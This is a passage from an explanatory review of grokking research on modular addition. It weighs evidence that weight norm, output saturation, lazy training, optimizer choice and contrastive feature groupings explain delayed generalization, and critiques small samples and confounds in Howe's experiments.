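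Truong and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their norm-separation law, a delay requires the norm to be larger when the network fits its training data than after it generalizes. But Prieto and colleagues' StableMax networks generalized late while their norm rose. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha also found late generalization with a rising norm and no weight decay, on handwritten digits and film reviews. The theorem assumes weight decay, so these runs don't disprove it, but they show that a delay can have another cause.

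Even where the norm does fall, generalization may cause the fall. Lyle and colleagues attribute to Varma and colleagues the view that the network first finds a general solution that can produce the right answers with smaller weights, and weight decay can then lower the norm without harming accuracy.

The controlled evidence is stronger for saturation, because Truong changed the logits without changing the norm. But that evidence applies only to cross-entropy, and his experiment with the embedding shows that the logits alone don't determine how quickly grokking happens.

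### Muon reaches a different solution

Wang found that Muon and AdamW reached different solutions on modular addition. At generalization, the largest singular value was 5.5 with standard Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. If Muon only moved faster along weak directions, it should have reached much the same solution as AdamW, but sooner. Part of the difference in singular values may come directly from Muon's updates, which give every direction nearly equal strength and so keep any single direction from building up quickly.

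The embeddings differed too, with most of the power in a few Fourier frequencies under AdamW and spread almost evenly under Muon. Wang measured this with the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the squared shares of power. It is 1 if one frequency has all the power and about 0.021 if 48 frequencies share it equally. The ratio was 0.085 for AdamW and 0.022 for Muon.

An even spectrum might mean that Muon had left the random starting embedding unchanged. To test this, Wang divided the distance each embedding had moved by its starting norm and got about 0.99 for both optimizers. Wang concludes that both rewrote the embedding equally. But an embedding that weight decay had shrunk almost to zero, without reorganizing it, would also score about 0.99, and its spectrum would stay as even as at the start. Comparing the directions of the vectors before and after training would distinguish rewriting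 from shrinkage.

An even average doesn't rule out a Fourier solution either, because each neuron could use one frequency, with different neurons using different ones. The singular values still suggest that Muon doesn't just follow the same training trajectory faster.

### Does the delay last as long as the lazy phase?

The neural tangent kernel gives the lazy regime a precise meaning. For a network with a single output f, it is

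K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output for input x with respect to the weights. If gradient descent takes a small step to correct the output for x′, the output for x changes in proportion to K(x, x′). If K stays constant during training, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

The earlier example with output a·u·v shows how to detect lazy training from the kernel. Its kernel is a²(u² + v²), and both weights start at 1. Raising the output by 1 doubles the kernel if a = 1 but increases it by only 1% if a = 100.

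Xu and colleagues compared four embeddings and found that this kernel changed similarly with or without a delay in generalization. A longer lazy phase therefore can't explain why only some of the networks generalized late.

The result doesn't rule out lazy training as part of the cause. In Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues' account, lazy training delays generalization only if the starting features suit the task poorly. With Fourier inputs, a nearly fixed kernel may already be good enough to generalize, so the same lazy phase would cause no delay. The measurement also shows how much the kernel changes but not whether the change helps with addition.

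### Blocking the reorganization of hidden vectors

If the delay is the time a network needs to build features, interfering with them should lengthen it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a preprint, tested this using the entropy of the hidden vectors' variance:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d

Here p_k is the share of the variance along the k-th main direction, and d is the number of entries in a vector. H is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it is all in one direction. In all ten main runs with a one-layer transformer, H fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps before. For vectors with 128 entries, an H of 0.61 corresponds to variance spread equally over about 19 directions.

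Mixing the hidden representations during training kept the entropy from falling and delayed generalization by 5,020 steps. The weight norm could have caused that delay, so Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to follow the baseline's norm. The delay grew to 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 networks still generalized.

A change in the norm therefore doesn't explain the slowdown. But mixing may slow learning in other ways, for instance by disturbing useful features along with the entropy. The entropy also fell in feed-forward networks that never generalized. Concentrating the variance in fewer directions is not enough for generalization, because those directions also have to suit the task.

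### Howe's three groupings

Howe varied the content of the features while keeping the form of the intervention the same. He added a contrastive loss to the standard one-layer transformer for addition modulo 97. The loss takes each training pair's final hidden vector, projects it to 64 entries and rescales it to length 1. If z_i is the result for pair i, the extra loss for that pair is the average, over the other pairs q in its group, of

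−log [ exp(z_i·z_q / 0.1) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j / 0.1) ]

This is low when vectors in the same group point the same way and vectors in different groups point in different directions. Howe compared three ways of forming the groups:

- **By (a + b) mod 97.** The pairs (60, 50) and (10, 3) belong together because both sums give 13. This is the true grouping for the task.
- **By (a − b) mod 97.** The pairs (60, 50) and (13, 3) belong together because both differences are 10. This is wrong for addition but needs the same Fourier features. The formula for cos(w(a−b)) differs from the one for cos(w(a+b)) only in the sign between its two products.
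- **At random.** Howe shuffled the answers once and grouped the pairs by the result. The groups have the same sizes as the true ones, but a network can reproduce them only by memorizing them.

He multiplied the extra loss by a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 1 and gave every run 50,000 epochs.

| Training | Generalized | Median generalization time (epochs) | Earliest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
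| True grouping, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| True grouping, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| True grouping, strength 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Grouping by a − b, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random grouping, all strengths | 0 of 20 | – | – |

In total, 22 of 30 runs generalized with the true grouping. The difference in success rate between the true and random groupings is too large to be chance. Howe's significance test treats all runs as independent, although he reused the same seeds at several strengths. But even 8 successes in 10 runs against none in 5 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

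The true grouping did not reliably improve on ordinary training. Every ordinary run succeeded, while 8 of the 30 runs with the true grouping stalled. At the two lower strengths, the median run was also slower than the baseline run with the same seed. The best run with the true grouping was 2.75 times as fast as its baseline, compared with about 1.6 times for the best run grouped by a − b. Howe attributes acceleration only to the true grouping. This holds for the medians and the large gains, but not for every run.

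The random grouping is also not a neutral control, because it continually requires features that memorize. Its failure shows that this requirement can block generalization, but not that a lack of the right features causes the delay in ordinary training.

### Replaying the weight norm

The contrastive loss raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To separate the effect of the norm from that of the grouping, Howe recorded the norm at every epoch of runs with the true grouping and imposed it on 15 networks with the same starting weights and training pairs but no contrastive loss. None of them generalized, including one given the norm of a run that had generalized twice as fast as its baseline.

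The larger norm therefore didn't produce the gains. However, the replay matched only the norm. Logits in the replay grew to around 10,000 and the predictions saturated, while the contrastive loss kept the networks' confidence at about 0.6 to 0.7. The true grouping may have succeeded at high norms partly because the extra loss kept the outputs from saturating. Howe responds that the random grouping kept confidence equally low and still failed. But the random grouping also pushes the network to memorize, so its failure doesn't show what low confidence would do alone. Replaying the norm while using Truong's temperature to match the confidence seen under the contrastive loss would test this.

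Howe also ran the replay in the opposite direction, imposing the baseline's norm on networks with the true grouping. Together with the clamp experiments, this gives a comparison at three levels of the norm:

| Weight norm | Cross-entropy alone | With the true grouping, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped at 45 | About as fast as with the grouping | 10 of 10, 8.6 times as fast as the baseline |
| Same as in ordinary training, up to about 57 | 10 of 10, the baseline | 10 of 10, 6.6 times as fast |
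| Same as with the extra loss, 105 to 150 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 10, 1.25 times as fast |

The middle row is the best evidence that the grouping itself speeds up generalization, because the two sets of runs share seeds and have the same norm at every epoch. However, their logits are not matched. Grouping by a − b under the same replay would be a good check. If those networks also generalized 6.6 times as fast, the speedup would not be due to the specific grouping used.

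The top row weakens Howe's conclusion that the delay is the time needed to form the right features. A clamp contains no information about addition, yet with the norm clamped at 45, the network generalizes as fast without the true grouping as with it, as Howe acknowledges in his follow-up. He can still be right about what the network has to build. A network that adds with Fourier features can't generalize before it has them, so any method that shortens the delay must help them form sooner. The norm, the logits and the speed along weak directions may determine how long that takes.

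For the same reason, the order of events adds little evidence. In all 51 of Howe's runs that generalized, either the hidden vectors had begun to cluster by answer or the embedding had concentrated on a few frequencies before test accuracy rose. We would expect this order no matter what slows the development of these features.

### A race between features and saturation

Howe explains the stalled runs as a race between two effects of the true grouping. It helps useful features form, but it also raises the norm, which pushes the outputs towards saturation. The network generalizes early if the features form first, but learning slows down if the norm rises first. The stalled networks were still improving slowly when their runs ended, and one had reached 28% test accuracy.

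If this is right, holding the norm down should prevent stalls. Clamping the norm, replaying the baseline's norm and fading the extra loss out by epoch 10,000 each gave 10 successes in 10 runs, compared with 8 in 10 without them. A difference of two runs could easily be chance. When Howe pooled the replay and fading runs at two strengths, none of 40 stalled, compared with 6 of 20 without them. This is better evidence, although each group repeats the same ten seeds. The clamped runs were also faster, but this doesn't support the race explanation in particular, since clamping speeds up plain training too.

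Saturation may not explain the stalled runs, because Howe reports confidence of only 0.6 to 0.7 with the contrastive loss, which is far from saturated. Confidence may be higher than this typical figure in the stalled runs, or the high norm may slow them in another way, such as by lowering the effective learning rate. At a norm of 121, a step of a given length changes the weights' direction less than half as much as at 56. Plotting confidence separately for stalled and successful runs would help distinguish these explanations.

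### Which groupings help, and when?

In his follow-up, Howe tested a grouping that a network can learn but that seems to need different features. He put numbers into bands of ten and grouped pairs whose two numbers fell into the same bands, such as (12, 47) and (15, 41). Only 1 of 15 runs generalized. Howe concludes that a learnable grouping must also suit the features of the general solution.

His claim that Fourier features can't express the bands is too strong. The sine and cosine at the lowest frequency are enough to identify any number from 0 to 96, and therefore its band. The bands may instead favour low frequencies, which barely distinguish neighbouring answers. Measuring which frequencies these networks learned would show whether the problem is a different kind of feature or a poor choice of Fourier features.

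A grouping that used no labels worked better. Howe grouped only (a, b) with (b, a), which requires knowing that addition is commutative but not knowing any answers. These mirror pairs always have the same sum, so they form a small, correct part of the true grouping. Only 31% of the training pairs had their mirror image in the training set, yet all 15 runs generalized, with a median speed-up of 2.7×. The norm also rose less, to a median peak of 103 instead of 130, which may be why no run stalled.

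With the norm clamped at 45, the mirror grouping gave a median speed-up of 17 over five runs. Plain cross-entropy is nearly as fast at the best norm, so the grouping helps there mainly by removing the need to set the norm exactly.

Howe also applied the true grouping, at strength 1, for only part of the training:

| Epochs with the extra loss | Generalized | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 of 10 | 1.25 |
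| 0 to 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.7 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.9 |

Short exposure to the extra loss worked better than long exposure, which fits the idea that the loss does harm as well as good. Short exposure also avoids most of the extra computation. Howe concludes that early exposure is more effective than late exposure, because 2,000 epochs from the start gave a speed-up of 2.7, compared with 2.1 for the same number starting at epoch 2,000.

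But the later start alone could explain this difference, without a critical early period. Given the baseline's median of 19,950 epochs, the two speed-ups correspond to grokking at about 7,400 and 9,500 epochs. The gap is close to the 2,000 epochs by which the second group started later. The extra loss may therefore be just as effective at epoch 2,000 as at the beginning.

### What small samples and one task family allow

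Howe's clearest results are about whether networks generalize at all. A method with a 14% chance of success would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so 0 successes in 20 runs is strong evidence of a low success rate within the budget. Three successes in three runs is much weaker evidence of a high success rate, because a method that fails 63% of the time would also produce that result about 5% of the time. The comparison at a clamped norm of 45 and the tests on two-layer and feed-forward networks use three runs per setting, so their precise speed-ups deserve little weight.

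The contrast between true and random groupings also appeared on multiplication modulo 97. All five ordinary runs generalized, compared with four of five with the true grouping and none of five with the random one. This widens the evidence only slightly, because a network can use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. In two-layer transformers, the true grouping without a clamp succeeded in one of three runs, compared with three of three without the extra loss. With LayerNorm, it succeeded in two of five, compared with five of five. In both cases, every run succeeded when the norm was clamped.

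Modular addition is also unusual because researchers already know how networks solve it. Howe could choose a wrong grouping that needs Fourier features because he knew that the network uses them. Nobody can yet make that choice for images or text with the same confidence. The account also applies only where networks memorize first. On artificial grammar tasks, the median accuracy of Howe's networks reached 90% by epoch 500 and later fell to 73%, so there was no grokking delay to shorten.

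These studies are not fully independent. One group produced the norm-separation law, the clamp experiments, the temperature experiments and the entropy study. Its lead author, Truong, also commented on a draft of Howe's first paper and suggested adding a wrong but coherent grouping. The most useful replication would come from another group and use new seeds and a task whose solution doesn't use Fourier features.
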